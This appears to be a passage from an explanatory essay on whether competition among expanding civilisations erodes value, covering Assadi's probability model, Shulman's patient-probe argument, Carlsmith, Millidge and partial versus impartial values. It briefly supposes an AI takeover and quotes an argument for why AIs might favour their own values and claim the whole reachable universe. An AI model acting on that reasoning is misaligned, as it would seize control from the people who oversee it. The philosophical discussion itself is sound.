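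Each of Assadi's three ways out has some precedent. For world government, the only precedent is smaller governments, which can ban harmful practices that would otherwise benefit those who use them. For strong coordination, Assadi gives the example of Alanya, in Turkey, where fishers agreed in the 1970s to draw lots for numbered fishing spots and move along one place each day. They enforced the rules themselves, which is much easier between boats within sight of each other than between settlements around different stars. For strong defence, the example is the Andaman Islands, whose people could keep hunting and gathering because farmers didn't yet have the ships to reach them.

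Assadi's multiplication shows how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger. Suppose you put the chance of having no world government at 80%, the chance of having no strong coordination in that case at 70%, and the chance of having no strong defence if both are missing at 50%. By Assadi's formula, the chance that competition determines the future is then at least

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

or 28%. A 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would reduce this to about 22%. To get the original figure below 5% without changing the first two estimates, you would have to be more than 91% sure that defence will be strong enough.

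This also affects how a rival's future compares with ours. Suppose a future that our side chose would be worth 1, but one determined by competition would be worth only 0.25. If there is a 28% chance that competition determines our future, its expected value is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.25, or 0.79. A rival that would take everything, end the competition and build a future worth 0.5 would then have an r of about 0.63, not 0.5. This increase wouldn't apply to a rival that left the competition running.

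Assadi doesn't conclude that we should welcome a single ruler. World government could become a permanent global tyranny, with no free country left to show its subjects a better way of life. Also, if competition has determined most of history, we should be less confident that our decisions can stop value erosion now.

### Why competitors might keep their values

A civilisation that wants happy lives might keep up with Shulman's Locusts, who want only to spread, by putting off its own aims until the race is over. Shulman thinks that carrying the instructions for this would hardly slow its probes. A probe would need an AI, star maps and a huge technical library anyway, and the extra instructions might add only a billionth to its data. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the probe might travel only a trillionth slower. After 10 billion light years, it would be 0.01 light years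 behind, which is less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light.

The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before that tiny handicap matters. In an infinite universe, it would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. Probes could use error-correcting codes to keep their instructions from mutating. Near the end of the race, the happier civilisation would have no reason to burn the last stars for speed, because there would be nowhere left to send probes. Even if the Locusts took half the reachable universe, the rest could be half as good as having all of it.

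This strategy depends on patience. Commenters on Shulman's post thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, though patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Someone also has to want to build such probes, and defence has to be strong enough that owners don't spend everything they have on guarding their stars.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less reassured in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He worries that good values might have inherent disadvantages against values that favour growth and power for their own sake, even after people have learned to control AI. One commenter guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if defenders lacked a large enough advantage.

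Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that human values came from harsh competition. Competition can therefore produce values we admire. But our ancestors competed with others of roughly equal strength, whom they often needed as allies. A rival that controlled the Sun's energy might gain little from being kind to anyone weaker.

Shulman's argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. A patient paperclip maximiser could cross the universe as efficiently as a patient humanitarian. If competition mainly rewards patience and the ability to keep one's goals, it won't necessarily make a rival's future worse, but it won't improve it either. The difference in value between the competitors' futures would depend mostly on what each competitor wanted when it set out.

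### Preferring our own values

People might also prefer their own values without thinking them better, much as parents prefer their own children. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts two outlooks. "Mundane Mandy" wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. "Galaxy-brain Gavin" is impartial, cares about the size of the future and doesn't mind what its inhabitants are made of. The essay proposes reserving nearby space for Mandy, which is one way to respect her preference without giving her everything.

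How bad a rival is depends heavily on which outlook one takes. Consider two extreme rivals.

| View | Leaves everyone on Earth safe and rich, but fills other galaxies with unconscious machinery | Kills everyone, but fills the galaxies with happy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial, and more happy lives are always better | Nearly everything lost | Little lost |
| Person-affecting | Little lost | Nearly everything lost |
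| Strictly suffering-focused | Possibly a gain, if other settlers would have caused suffering | Depends on how much suffering there is; the happiness adds nothing |
| Partial to human life and culture | Its future beyond Earth lost | Nearly everything lost |

On a person-affecting view, delay can also be a serious loss. Another participant in the online debate valued a future with aligned AI at 100% if the AI arrived tomorrow but 50% if it arrived in a century, because most of the people, communities and values this person cared about would be gone by then. The participant valued a future in which unaligned AI arrived tomorrow at 15%. The participant hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, but on those figures a century's delay would lose more than half as much value as the arrival of unaligned AI tomorrow.

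On views that focus on reducing total suffering, a machine that filled the galaxies with unconscious objects might be better than our own descendants. Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space settlement by humans or post-humans would cause more suffering than it reduced. But a machine whose goals gave no weight to suffering might create vast numbers of suffering workers if that helped achieve them, so it would be reckless to welcome one without knowing how it would operate.

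Partiality makes an imposed delay harder to justify to anyone outside our own group. *Alignment and Succession* asks why, if people may favour their own values, AIs shouldn't do the same and take the whole reachable universe for themselves. Preferring our own future may give us a reason to resist a rival, but the rival has an equally good reason to continue, because it prefers its own. A neutral judge would have no reason to side with either, and would probably tell them to share.

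Impartial claims are different, because they can contradict each other. If we say our future would be twice as good as the rival's and the rival says the reverse, at least one of us is wrong (unless both futures are worthless). Suppose the better future is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and we are 70% confident that ours is better. Our future is then worth 0.85 on average and the rival's 0.65, so r should be about 0.76, not 0.5. If we have no more reason to trust our judgement than the rival's, r should be 1.

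How much to adjust depends on why the rival disagrees. If a foreign country's philosophers have heard our arguments and still think their future would be better, that is some evidence that we are mistaken. A machine that pursues paperclips and has no view about what is good gives us no such evidence.
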